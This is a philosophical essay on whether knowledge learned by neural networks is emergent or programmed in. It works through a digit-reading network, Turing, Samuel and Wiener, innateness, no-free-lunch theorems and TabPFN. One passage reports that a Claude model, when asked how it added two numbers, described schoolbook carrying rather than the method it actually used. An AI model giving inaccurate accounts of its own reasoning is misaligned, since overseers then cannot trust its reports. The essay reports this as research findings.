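# Is Knowledge Learned from Data Emergent or Pre-programmed in Statistical Models?

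## Trained models and the two opposing arguments

A statistical learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers that training adjusts to fit data. Many spam filters are statistical learning models, and so are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one word (or piece of a word) after another. A model starts with little or no knowledge of its subject and, if training goes well, ends up with a good deal. Knowledge here means structured information, such as facts and regularities, that lets the model handle cases outside its data, whether or not it understands that information.

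Some researchers describe the knowledge that a program acquires in this way as emergent, meaning roughly that it arises from many simple parts working together, although none of the parts has it. Others argue that people indirectly programmed the knowledge in advance by choosing the design, the training goal and the data.

*Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning* (Buckner, 2023) connects current work on neural networks with the old dispute between nativists, who trace human knowledge to what is inborn in the mind, and empiricists, who trace it to experience. Buckner quotes a 1950 passage in which Alan Turing framed the matter in terms of programming. Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, and he hoped that the child's brain would contain so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. Under this plan, a programmer writes the learner and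 education supplies the rest.

### Training a small network

A program that reads handwritten digits is small enough to follow from start to finish. The online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* describes one in its chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*. The program receives a scanned 28-by-28-pixel image of a single digit and has to identify the digit.

The builder first settles the architecture, which is the fixed arrangement of the model's parts. A neural network consists of simple units in layers. This one has 784 input units, one for the darkness of each pixel, then a middle layer of 30 units, then ten output units, one per digit. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and each connection carries a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. A unit in the middle or output layer adds up what arrives, adds one further number of its own,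 and squeezes the total *z* into the range between 0 and 1 with the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). The output unit with the highest value gives the answer. All told the network has 23,860 adjustable numbers, its weights. (The textbook keeps that word for the 23,820 numbers on the connections and calls the other 40 "biases".)

Even the number of output units was a human choice. Four would be enough to represent the ten digits, because four on-off values give sixteen combinations. The textbook uses ten because, when people try both designs, the one with ten outputs learns better.

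Next the program draws the starting weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero. At this stage the network contains no information about digits.

Training also needs an objective, a quantity to reduce or increase. Here it is the average squared error,

C = (1/2*n*) Σ ‖*y* − *a*‖²,

where *n* is the number of training images, *a* is the list of ten values that the network outputs for an image, and *y* is the list that it ought to output. For an image of a 6, *y* has a 1 in the place for 6 and zeros everywhere else. It might seem more natural to count correct answers directly. The trouble is that a tiny change in one weight usually leaves that count exactly where it was, and so gives no hint about which way to move the weight. The squared error changes smoothly.

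The data are 50,000 images of handwritten digits from a standard collection called MNIST, each labeled with the correct digit. The handwriting comes from 250 people, half of them US Census Bureau employees and half high-school students.

Then the adjusting begins. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its article *Connectionism*, gives a simple rule for it, the delta rule, which works for networks without a middle layer:

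change of weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × input.

Take a network that sorts animals by their features, and look at the weight between the input "has hooves" and the output "horse". Suppose the animal is a horse, the input is 1, the output is 0.3 when it should be 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The weight then goes up by 0.1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.07, so the "horse" output will be slightly higher for the next hoofed animal. A more general version of the rule, backpropagation, calculates how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed to the error, so those weights can be adjusted too. The digit program adjusts all its weights this way after every ten images, making 5,000 adjustments in each of its thirty passes through the data.

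The test uses 10,000 images from a different 250 people, none of them used in training. The network classified 9,129 images correctly after one pass, compared with about 1,000 for random guessing. Its best score was 9,542, after the 29th pass. These figures come from the best of three runs, whose results varied somewhat because each started with different random weights.

The builder picks the learning rate, and the choice matters a great deal. The run above used 3.0. With a rate of 100, the same network finished at 982, which is no better than guessing. A larger network with a rate of 0.001 had reached only 2,142 after thirty passes.

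### Programs with written rules

In ordinary programming, a person first works out how to solve the problem, then writes the solution down as rules for the machine to run. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives a simple example, a rule that takes any sentence of the form "p and q" and returns p, so that "Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower" yields "Fred likes broccoli".

*Neural Networks and Deep Learning* warns that anyone who tries to write precise rules for recognizing digits, such as that a 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right, soon gets lost in exceptions and special cases. The training program, by comparison, is 74 lines long, and none of them describe loops or strokes.

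Some cases are intermediate, such as the textbook's classifier that identifies digits by their darkness. A person chose to use darkness, and the program then calculated ten numbers from the data, the average darkness of the training images for each digit (a 2 usually has more ink than a 1). It classified each new image by the closest average and got 2,225 of the 10,000 test images right.

Official descriptions of AI emphasize the contrast between learning and programming. The European Union's AI Act is meant to exclude software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons", according to *Recital 12*, which also names the capability to infer as a key characteristic of AI systems. The word "solely" matters because people did write 74 lines of the digit reader. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tells its users that its models learn their behaviours from data and that nobody programs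 them explicitly, and compares the process, with some reservations, to training a dog.

### The argument against emergence

The case for saying that trained-in knowledge is not emergent runs as follows.

1. A trained model's code, starting weights, data and random draws fix its behaviour.
2. If things that people supplied fix a behaviour, then people have programmed that behaviour.
3. Nothing that people have programmed is emergent.

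Therefore the model's knowledge is not emergent.

The premises are about behaviour and the conclusion is about knowledge, so the conclusion follows only if whatever determines a model's behaviour also determines its knowledge. That assumption seems safe enough, because the knowledge is stored in the weights and the same four ingredients determine the final weights.

Hardly anyone needs to dispute the premise about what fixes behaviour, provided behaviour means the output for every possible input. Where a language model picks its words partly by chance, those random draws also count among the things that fix its behaviour. The premise is then close to a description of how computers work. Repeating the digit run with the same images and the same random draws should produce the same 23,860 numbers.

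The step from "fixed by what people supplied" to "programmed" is far more doubtful, because "supplied" covers very different acts. The programmer typed the code. People chose the bell curve that the starting weights came from, but not the individual weights. The census employees and students supplied the handwriting, and it would be odd to say that they were programming a computer. A defender of this step can answer that people still shaped the data. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report on large models that developers adapt to many tasks, holds that people create all data, and that even the most permissive crawl of the internet involves selection. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, raise the bolder possibility that language itself acts as a kind of programming language, in which case training on text has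 implicitly programmed the model. They add that there is no definitive evidence for this.

OpenAI's experience suggests the opposite. The company writes down how its models should behave and trains them to behave that way, but *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the document. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. If programming a behaviour means making the machine do what one intended, OpenAI did not program these results, even though it supplied their causes. If supplying the causes is enough, OpenAI programmed even the mistakes, as programmers do when they write bugs.

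The premise that nothing programmed is emergent rests mostly on how people use the word. Krakauer and colleagues observe that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because somebody designed or trained them to produce a target behaviour. They contrast these systems with quartz, which is piezoelectric (it produces a voltage under pressure) because of the joint action of its silicon and oxygen atoms, not because any design, learning or selection aimed at that property. They write that if extensive training "programs" a property into a network, one would hardly describe the resulting behaviour as emergent.

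They only partly support the argument, though. They also hold that every engineered system must have some capabilities that are emergent in a causal sense, since it has to work regardless of irrelevant small-scale detail, and they allow for emergence in trained networks. McClelland (2010), in *Emergence in Cognitive Science*, is further from the premise. He points to adaptive programs that became better at board games than their designers, and he counts the gambits and strategies in their play as emergent. Anyone who keeps the premise must deny either that those strategies were emergent or that people programmed them.

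### The argument for emergence

The opposing argument starts from what is missing from the code.

1. Nobody wrote the knowledge into the program.
2. No single part of the model contains the knowledge.
3. Knowledge that meets both of these conditions is emergent.

Therefore the model's knowledge is emergent.

The digit reader is already decent evidence that nobody wrote the knowledge in, and larger models provide more striking cases. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the internal steps by which one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. Researchers found two paths running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other computing its exact last digit, although nobody had given the model an algorithm for addition. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one,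 which is how people explain sums in writing. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so this account is partial. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes another case, GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that could take on a new task from a description in its prompt. Nobody had specifically trained it to do this or expected that it could.

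An opponent will reply that looking only at "the program" leaves out the data, where people did write the knowledge down. The training images came with 50,000 correct answers, and people wrote the text from which language models learn. This reply is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Sums and their answers appear throughout the written record, but it is harder to credit any writer with the two-path method.

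The claim that no single part contains the knowledge comes from a tradition of modelling the mind with neural networks. McClelland illustrates it with a network that John Hopfield described in 1982. Hopfield stored a memory by making small changes to the weights between many units. Starting from a distorted version of the memory, the units switched on and off one at a time until the network settled, usually into the original pattern. The memory was a state of the entire network and was not stored separately in any part. Networks that spread information in this way often keep working after losing some of their connections, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. This is what one would expect if no single connection held anything essential.

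This premise has opponents too. McClelland acknowledges researchers who think it crucial that the mind contains units standing for individual things. Anthropic's work also complicates the premise, because its researchers can locate features, which are pieces of a model's internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. When they asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This suggests that something inside the model represents Texas in particular. It is unclear whether a feature is a "part" in the sense that the premise needs, or whether knowing that Austin is the capital of Texas amounts to more than having the feature.

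The claim that the two conditions are enough for emergence is based on a common definition, reported by McClelland, in which an emergent property belongs to a whole system and to none of its components. The darkness rule is a problem for this claim. Its ten averages came from the data, not from a programmer, and the program has to compare all ten to tell the digits apart. The rule's small stock of knowledge therefore seems to meet both conditions, but few people would call ten averages an emergent phenomenon. A defender of the claim can accept that this knowledge is emergent or tighten one of the conditions. Krakauer and colleagues would also require evidence that the network has organised itself internally in a way that permits a shorter description of what it does.

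### Why both words need definitions

The two conclusions seem to contradict each other, but the factual premises are compatible. Code, data and chance could determine everything about the digit reader even if nobody wrote its knowledge into the code. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the premises that connect such facts with the words "programmed" and "emergent".

Careful writers use "programmed" in more than one way. The textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, on its opening page, *What this book is about*, calls neural networks a beautiful "programming paradigm" and soon afterward explains that nobody tells the computer how to solve the problem. Both remarks make sense, since a person programs the learning procedure, which then finds a solution. But the argument against emergence works only if the word means the same thing in its second and third premises. If "programmed"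 means "caused by what people supplied" in one and "designed to a known target" in the other, the conclusion does not follow, even if each premise is believable.

"Emergent" can also change meaning between the two arguments. If the argument against emergence uses it to mean that nobody aimed at the property, and the argument for emergence uses it to mean that no part of the system has the property, then both conclusions could be true of the same network. Neither side can appeal to established usage, because the scientific literature has no single accepted definition of emergence, as Krakauer and colleagues point out.

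## What counts as pre-programmed

Someone who calls a model's knowledge pre-programmed could mean any of four things:

- A person *wrote the knowledge down*, as a rule or a stored answer.
- The knowledge was *present before training*, however it got there.
- The code and the data, along with the starting weights and any random draws, *determine* the knowledge completely.
- The designer *aimed at* the knowledge.

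Ordinary software tends to fit all four descriptions, which is probably why people use one word for them. For example, a programmer wrote the rule that turns "p and q" into p, the rule was there from the first run, it determines the output, and it does what the programmer wanted.

A skill learned through training fits only some of these descriptions. The builder of the digit-reading network intended it to read digits, and the code, images and random draws determined the skill it learned. But the skill was not present before training, when the weights were random. It is less clear whether anyone wrote the skill down, since people supplied the correct answers for 50,000 training images but no rule for reading a new one.

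The second premise of the argument against emergence is that people have programmed a behaviour if the things they supplied determine it. If "programmed" means that those things determine the behaviour, the premise is true but close to empty, because its two halves mean the same thing. If it means that somebody wrote the behaviour down in full, or that the behaviour was present before training, the digit reader is a counterexample. If it means that the designer aimed at the behaviour, the premise fails whenever a model learns something in training that its developers did not want.

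The argument also depends on its third premise, that nothing programmed is emergent. This is plausible for behaviour that somebody wrote out in full. But if "programmed" includes behaviour that code and data merely determine, the premise rules out emergence in every computer simulation by definition. A defender might do better to combine two of the meanings and call a behaviour programmed when people both supplied its causes and aimed at it. That definition covers the digit reader but not behaviour that nobody expected, such as GPT-3's ability to take on new tasks from a description.

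### From Lovelace to Samuel

Charles Babbage planned the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer, in the first half of the nineteenth century but never completed it. Ada Lovelace, who wrote notes on the design in the 1840s, warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She thought the engine could not originate anything, but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform."

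Lovelace's examples suggest that her claim still allows a machine to produce something new. She noted that the engine could solve a formula that nobody had ever worked out, provided somebody knew the series of operations. One of her examples was a procedure for computing successive Bernoulli numbers, an endless sequence used in several branches of mathematics. A person writes down the procedure, and it determines numbers that nobody has yet seen.

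In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing accepted that Lovelace had no evidence of machines that could learn, but argued that the Analytical Engine might have been able to learn anyway. A general-purpose computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other digital machine, so if any digital machine can learn, the engine could in principle have learned too.

Turing also took up a variant of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. He blamed the objection on the mistaken assumption, which he thought was especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. One of his own programs, which used only 1,000 units of storage on the Manchester computer, answered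 each sixteen-figure number with another number. Turing defied anyone to work out from its answers how it would respond to a number they had not tried. So even when a short program determines every answer, someone who sees only its answers may be unable to predict the next one.

Turing also used his idea of a child machine to answer the claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. He reckoned that about sixty programmers might write an adult mind in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away, and he wanted a quicker way. He proposed teaching a child machine with rewards and punishments, and also with orders in a symbolic language. He expected that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine, which he thought made the claim a strange one.

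Turing explained how a machine can learn even though its rules of operation should describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He said that those rules never change, and that learning alters only more limited rules that hold temporarily. In the digit reader, learning changes the weights but not the 74 lines of code.

Turing used "programme" in two senses. He defined programming a machine to carry out an operation as putting in the table of instructions that will make it do so, which is close to writing the behaviour down. But when he considered giving the child machine a complete system of logic, he called the system "programmed in" and added that the machine would not have to learn it. In this second sense, what is programmed is what the machine has before its education begins, as opposed to what it learns.

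By 1960, Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, had built a program that played checkers and improved with practice. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) explained how such programs worked. A programmer supplies a list of factors, such as pieces gained or lost and the mobility of the pieces, and the program scores each possible move by giving every factor a numerical weight. Occasionally it stops playing and uses its record of past games to find the weights that best separate wins from losses. After ten to twenty hours of this, Samuel's program was clearly better at checkers than he was.

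Wiener used this example to dispute the saying that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. He argued that machines can and do overcome some of their designers' limitations. He admitted that the list of factors was rigid and that the programs played clumsily at the end of a game because they used one strategy throughout.

Samuel disagreed in a reply published in *Science* that September, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, except for rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

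Much depends on the word "derived". If whatever follows by rule from the programmer's instructions counts as "put in", then Samuel had put in the winning weights, although he did not know what they were. He was right that his code, together with the games, determined them. Wiener was right that Samuel had not written them down and could not have played so well himself. On the narrower question of whether a program can outplay its programmer, the games had already settled the matter in Wiener's favour, although beating one programmer is a modest achievement. (The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* adds that Samuel's work later created a false impression that checkers was a solved game.)

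Two decades later, the two men's disagreement was still unresolved. In comments on an older essay of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later fears about automation as almost paranoid. He expected computers to move into many areas that Wiener had once thought closed to them, but he objected to blaming machines for what he called "man's failings".

A similar argument arose over AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, and its successors. The developers reported that they had trained later versions to superhuman strength without human examples, starting *tabula rasa* (from a blank slate). Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such claims are overstated. AlphaZero, the best known of these successors, did start without human games, but its developers had given it the rules of each game and a procedure for searching through possible moves.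 Both sides accept that AlphaZero discovered its strategies itself, but they disagree about how much it had before training.

### Innateness in brains and networks

Since Plato, philosophers have asked whether people's knowledge is innate or learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* describes a nativist about some body of knowledge as someone who thinks it belongs to an individual's initial state, or develops from that state without needing input from the environment. An empiricist thinks the knowledge comes from experience. According to an earlier version of the article, philosophers still disagree about whether any general account of innateness is satisfactory.

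Bates, Elman and colleagues (1998), in *Innateness and Emergentism*, treat innateness as a matter of degree, measured by how much information genes contribute to an outcome. They distinguish three levels, each with a counterpart in neural networks. The strongest claim is that representations are innate, which for a network means that somebody sets its weights in advance. A weaker claim is that the architecture is innate, including the type of unit, the learning rate, the number of layers and the connections between larger parts. The weakest claim is that timing is innate, such as when parts of the brain grow or, for a network, the order in which it receives its data.

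On this scale, very little of the digit reader is innate except its architecture. Its builder chose layers of 784, 30 and 10 units and the learning rate, but drew the initial weights at random and did not sort the training images from easy to hard.

Bates and colleagues use the scale to argue against inborn knowledge of grammar. They reason that knowledge that detailed would have to be in the fine wiring of the cortex, and that genes cannot specify some 10¹⁴ connections one by one. They assumed that humans have about a million genes, but current estimates are nearer 20,000, which makes the mismatch larger. They also describe experiments in which researchers diverted signals from an animal's eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, which then developed visual maps.

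Earlier in the 1990s, the philosopher Andy Clark questioned in *Minimal Rationalism* whether anyone can separate representation from architecture in a neural network. He discusses a network that could not learn a grammar until Elman divided the training sentences into batches, each of which prepared the network for the next. Leaving the sentences unsorted and giving the network a short memory that gradually lengthened had the same benefit, because at first the network could learn only from short, simple structures. Changing the network therefore had the same effect as changing the data. Hand-set weights can also act as architecture by sending some inputs to one group of units and the rest to another.

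Clark thinks these equivalences have a deeper reason. A conventional computer keeps its stored data apart from the machinery that processes them, but in a neural network the weights both store and process information. This is a good reason not to treat the three levels as sharply different kinds of thing, but it is a weaker objection to measuring how much information a builder put in at any level. Clark himself suggests that the levels differ mostly in generality. Splitting a network into three parts builds in the assumption that the problem has three parts, whereas hand-set weights can build in the solution.

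Clark's proposal, minimal rationalism, is that evolution or an engineer need only build in the smallest set of biases that will lead a learner to the right knowledge in a realistic environment. He illustrates it with "exclusive or", the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network needs a middle layer to compute this function, and even with one, training can fail. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, so it can get stuck at a setting that no small step improves, even when a better setting exists elsewhere. Clark reports that training reaches a solution if the starting weights are small. Small weights do not contain the solution, but they start the network at a point from which training can find it.

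Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi evolved simulated organisms that had to find food. Each organism had one network that learned to control its movement during its life and another that supplied the training signal. After about twenty generations of a hundred organisms each, the organisms were good at finding food. When the researchers turned off learning in a later organism's movement network, it performed terribly, so it had not inherited the skill. But when they replaced the network's inherited starting weights with random ones, the organism could not learn the skill at all.

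These inherited weights make it hard to say whether the organism's knowledge was present before training. Clark counts them as a kind of innate knowledge, although he concedes that no sentence in ordinary language can state what the organism knew. The difficulty with this view is deciding which other aids to learning would also count as knowledge. The digit reader did no better than guessing with a learning rate of 100, so it needed a sensible learning rate to succeed, but hardly anybody would call a learning rate knowledge of digits. Small starting weights are a similar case. Clark treats them as a remedy for one particular problem, but network builders use them for problems of all kinds. It seems better to say that the organisms inherited a specific aid to learning and acquired the knowledge later.

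The philosopher Robert Long defines nativism in AI without having to say what starting weights "know". He calls an AI system nativist if its initial state has domain-specific features, which are useful for only one subject matter, and empiricist if its initial state has only domain-general features, which are useful for many. The food-finding organisms are nativist by this definition, because evolution had fitted their starting weights to one task and one teacher.

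The definition is harder to apply to the digit reader, because its ten-unit output layer could count as specific to digits or as suited to any task with ten possible answers. Some critics would give up the idea of domain specificity, though Margolis and Laurence defend it in *Making sense of domain specificity* (2023). Philosophers often place nativism and empiricism on a continuum, from many specialised learning systems to a few general ones, and that fits the digit reader better than a strict test.

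Long's definition also classifies whole systems, so it does not establish where any one piece of knowledge came from. A system with a single specialised feature could still learn nearly everything it knows. Specialised representations do not show that knowledge is innate either. As Bates and colleagues point out, anyone who is good at a specialised task must have specialised representations for it, whether innate or learned.

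### Number sense without training

Some structure exists in a network before training even though nobody specified it. In 2021 Kim and colleagues gave random weights to AlexNet, a well-known design for recognising images. They showed it pictures of dots and found units that responded most strongly to a particular number of dots. They attributed this to units in earlier layers, some of which happen to respond more as the number of dots grows, while others respond less. A later unit that happens to combine both kinds can respond most strongly to a number in between.

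The architecture and the random initial weights determine this tuning without any training data, and AlexNet's designers were not aiming for it. If such tuning counts as knowledge, then knowledge could in principle be present before training without anyone having programmed it in the ordinary sense.

There are reasons to doubt that it does. Random networks have many such preferences. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, a follow-up study, describes units selective for faces and for 39 of 1,000 classes of object. In *Recognition ability of untrained neural networks to symbolic numbers*, Zhou, Chen and Wang (2022) tested a two-layer network with random weights on images from MNIST, the collection used for the digit reader. Some of its units preferred particular digits, and more than half preferred either 0 or 5. People invented these symbols, so a preference for the shape 5 in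 a random network can hardly be knowledge of what 5 means; the random weights respond to differences in shape.

Making a network that is really untrained also takes care. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, an earlier study from the same group, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) started with a trained AlexNet and shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling destroys the arrangement that training produced but keeps the same mix of large and small values, which is also a product of training. Random starting weights, as in the 2021 study, do not have this problem.

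Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, studied what happens to number-selective units when a network learns about number. Their network had already learned to recognise objects, so the study does not directly test untrained networks. The network had four layers modelled on areas of the brain and had to report how many dots, from one to nine, were in an image. Its accuracy started at 13.1%, compared with 11% for guessing, and rose to 97.5% after five passes through the training data and 99.6% after fifty.

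Few of the original units survived this unchanged. In the final layer, only 2.9% of the units that had responded to number alone kept the same preferred number. About 80% no longer responded to number alone, and 17% switched to another number. Under a looser criterion that included units that also responded to features such as dot size, 13.6% kept their preference. Disabling the surviving units did not reduce accuracy, but disabling all the other units in that layer reduced it sharply.

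This is fairly strong evidence that, in this network at least, the trained skill did not depend on the early number units. Mistry and colleagues also note that other researchers have found possible flaws in the methods used to identify such units. The results are compatible with *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, which attributes number sense to architecture and learning together, and they do not show that architecture is unimportant.

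### Training on invented data

TabPFN is a better example for the view that trained-in knowledge is pre-programmed. Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced it in 2022 and presented an extended version in 2025. The model makes predictions from tables, such as hospital records with a row for each patient. Its designers trained it on millions of synthetic tables. They wrote a program that repeatedly creates a random network of causes and effects, generates a table from it, and hides some of the entries for the model to predict. After training, the model can fill in missing answers in a user's real table without any change to its weights. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, the 2025 version did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

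The program that invents the tables expresses a prior, the probability that a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing data. A prior is one way to state an inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. Let φ be a possible process for generating a table, and let *D* be the rows whose answers the user already has. For a new row *x*, the ideal prediction of the answer *y* is

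p(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ p(*y* | *x*, φ) p(φ | *D*) dφ.

In words, one averages the predictions of all possible processes, weighting each prediction by how probable its process is given *D*. That probability depends on the prior and on how well the process accounts for *D*. For a prior as rich as TabPFN's, nobody can calculate the average exactly, but training produces a network that approximates it.

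The designers therefore defined the ideal predictions without being able to work them out, much as Lovelace's procedure defined Bernoulli numbers that nobody had seen. They aimed at the result, and they wrote both the code and the source of all the training data. So this case avoids an objection one could raise about the digit reader, that the people who supplied the handwriting were not programming anything. If training can ever amount to indirect programming, it is a strong candidate.

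Even so, the designers wrote down only some of what the model learns. They wrote assumptions about what tables tend to be like, but not the method of prediction that the weights carry out, and they knew nothing about any particular hospital. If the model learns that a certain blood test predicts a certain disease, that information comes from the hospital's own records. The method was absent when the designers began but is already there when a user opens the model, so whether it was present before training depends on which training one means.

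### Copied weights

Suppose an engineer copies all 23,860 weights from the trained digit reader into a new network with the same architecture. The new network can read digits immediately, before any training of its own. The engineer intended it to have this skill and, in a limited sense, even wrote the skill down by copying each number, but didn't need to know what any of the numbers did.

The copy has innate representations, the strongest kind of innateness on the scale that Elman and colleagues proposed. Their argument about genes does not apply to a machine, because a computer file can specify every connection. By Long's definition, the copy is nativist and the original is empiricist, apart from the question about its ten output units. Yet the two networks contain the same numbers and give the same answer to every image.

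Developers routinely create cases like this when they adapt a trained model's weights to a new task. The network in Mistry's study, for example, began with weights from object recognition. Counting the original's training as part of the copy's history might remove the oddity, since both networks would then have learned to read digits from the same 50,000 images. That seems reasonable, but it means that nobody can tell from the model alone whether its knowledge was present before training. They also have to know where its weights came from and decide when its training began.

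## What a learner must bring to the data

The digit reader started with random weights, but its builder's other choices still influenced what it would conclude from the images. Many different rules fit any finite set of examples, and the examples alone cannot determine which rule to apply to a new case. To favour one rule, a learner needs an inductive bias. Because every learner that generalises must have such a bias, its knowledge can seem to be built in.

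### Oatmeal and Bayes' rule

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the need for a bias with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull in colour, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. A rule about which bowls are tasty labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

Suppose a learner has tried six of the eight kinds. None of the four cold kinds was tasty, and both of the hot, bright kinds were. Only the two hot, dull kinds remain. The results rule out 252 of the 256 rules and leave four:

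| A bowl is tasty if it is | Hot, dull and smelly | Hot, dull and not smelly |
|---|---|---|
| hot | yes | yes |
| hot and bright | no | no |
| hot, and either bright or smelly | yes | no |
| hot, and either bright or not smelly | no | yes |

All four rules fit the six results perfectly, and for each untried kind two of them give yes and two give no.

Bayes' rule tells a learner how to divide its confidence among hypotheses after seeing data. For a hypothesis *h* and data *D*,

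P(*h* | *D*) = P(*D* | *h*) P(*h*) / P(*D*).

P(*h*) is the prior. P(*D* | *h*) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Here it is 1 for a rule that fits all six results and 0 for any other rule. P(*D*) is the sum of P(*D* | *h*) P(*h*) over all 256 rules, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

If the learner gives every rule the same prior, 1/256, each of the four surviving rules ends up with a probability of 1/4, and each untried kind has exactly a 50% chance of being tasty. Trying a seventh kind would not help the learner predict the eighth, because one of the two remaining rules would classify it as tasty and the other would not, so the learner never generalises beyond the kinds it remembers tasting.

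Now suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.25 for "tasty if hot" and divides the other 0.75 equally among the remaining 255 rules, so that each gets about 0.003. After the same six results, the probability of the heat rule is

0.25 / (0.25 + 3 × 0.75/255) ≈ 0.966.

The chance that a hot, dull bowl is tasty is slightly higher, about 0.977, because such a bowl is also tasty under one of the other three rules. Since all four rules fit the results equally well, the learner's greater confidence in the heat rule comes entirely from the prior. If the right rule is "hot and bright", the learner will be confidently wrong about both untried kinds.

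### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert published a general version of this point in 1996. His no-free-lunch theorem concerns any procedure that turns training data into predictions. It counts errors only on inputs that are missing from the training data, and it averages them over every possible way of labelling the inputs, with equal weight for each. On that average, all procedures have the same expected error. With two possible labels,

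E[error of *A* on unseen inputs] = 1/2 for every learning procedure *A*.

For example, a learner that uses the heat rule predicts that both untried kinds of oatmeal are tasty. It would get both predictions right under one of the four surviving rules, one right under two of them, and none right under the other, for an average of one out of two. A learner that always predicted the opposite would have the same average.

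Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares two ways to choose among learning procedures. Cross-validation, a standard way, holds back some of the training data and picks the procedure that predicts them best, while "anti-cross-validation" picks the one that predicts them worst. Averaged over all possible labellings, the two methods do equally well on unseen inputs, although hardly any scientist would use the second.

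Critics have mostly attacked the averaging. Treating all labellings as equally likely means assuming that past cases are never any guide to new ones, so it is no surprise that nothing can learn in such a world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert should have justified this assumption but never did. Wolpert replies that he uses equal weights as a mathematical tool and does not claim that the world is like that. He adds that showing the real world to be different does not by itself favour any particular procedure. He seems to be right about this last point, because even in a world with patterns, a learner needs a bias that matches those particular patterns.

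Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker claim that avoids the dispute, which is that any procedure that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. This is enough to show that every such learner has a bias. They add that many standard methods require the user to supply a set of candidate rules in addition to data. Learning theory then guarantees, under certain conditions, a result nearly as good as the best candidate. With these methods, the user chooses much of the bias separately for each problem.

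A learner can also get some of its bias from earlier experience, but not all of it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that learning which bias to use is itself a learning problem, so the theorem applies to it as well. The paper's example is a toy version of evolution. Each creature has a fixed response to every number from 0 to 18, and each response is also a number in that range. A creature survives the day if its response to that day's number is the same number. Suppose the numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, and the fourth day brings a new number. If all possible sets of responses were equally common at the start, only one in nineteen of the survivors will get through the fourth day, which is no better than chance.

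The survivors do better if simple mechanisms, such as one that returns whatever number it receives, were more common at the start. Ebtekar and colleagues think this was probably true of early life, because molecules can form simple computing machines. All learning must therefore start with some bias, but it could be as general as a bias toward simple mechanisms.

### Where a neural network's bias comes from

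People who build neural networks seldom write down a prior. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, in *Bayesian models and neural networks*, explain that many ordinary design choices have the same effect as one. For example, builders often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step of training. Suppose that a Bayesian learner expects each weight *w* to be close to zero, following a bell curve with variance σ_w², and expects the correct answers *t* to scatter around the network's outputs *y* with variance σ_t². In a network without a middle layer, the most probable weights given the data are those that minimise

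Σ (*t* − *y*)² + (σ_t²/σ_w²) Σ *w*².

The first sum is the usual squared error, and the second is a penalty for large weights. Reducing their total step by step amounts to ordinary training with weight decay. Anyone who uses weight decay, even if only to keep the weights from growing too large, has therefore adopted a prior. Stopping training early has a similar effect in some special cases. A network can also learn its starting weights from many related tasks, and researchers have used this method to transfer priors into networks that learn language.

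But weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary networks on a standard collection of images with random labels, and the networks fitted the meaningless labels almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks labeled new images accurately, and they did only slightly worse without weight decay and two similar techniques. Such a network can evidently represent a vast number of useless rules that fit its training data, but training usually finds a useful one.

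### A preference for simple functions

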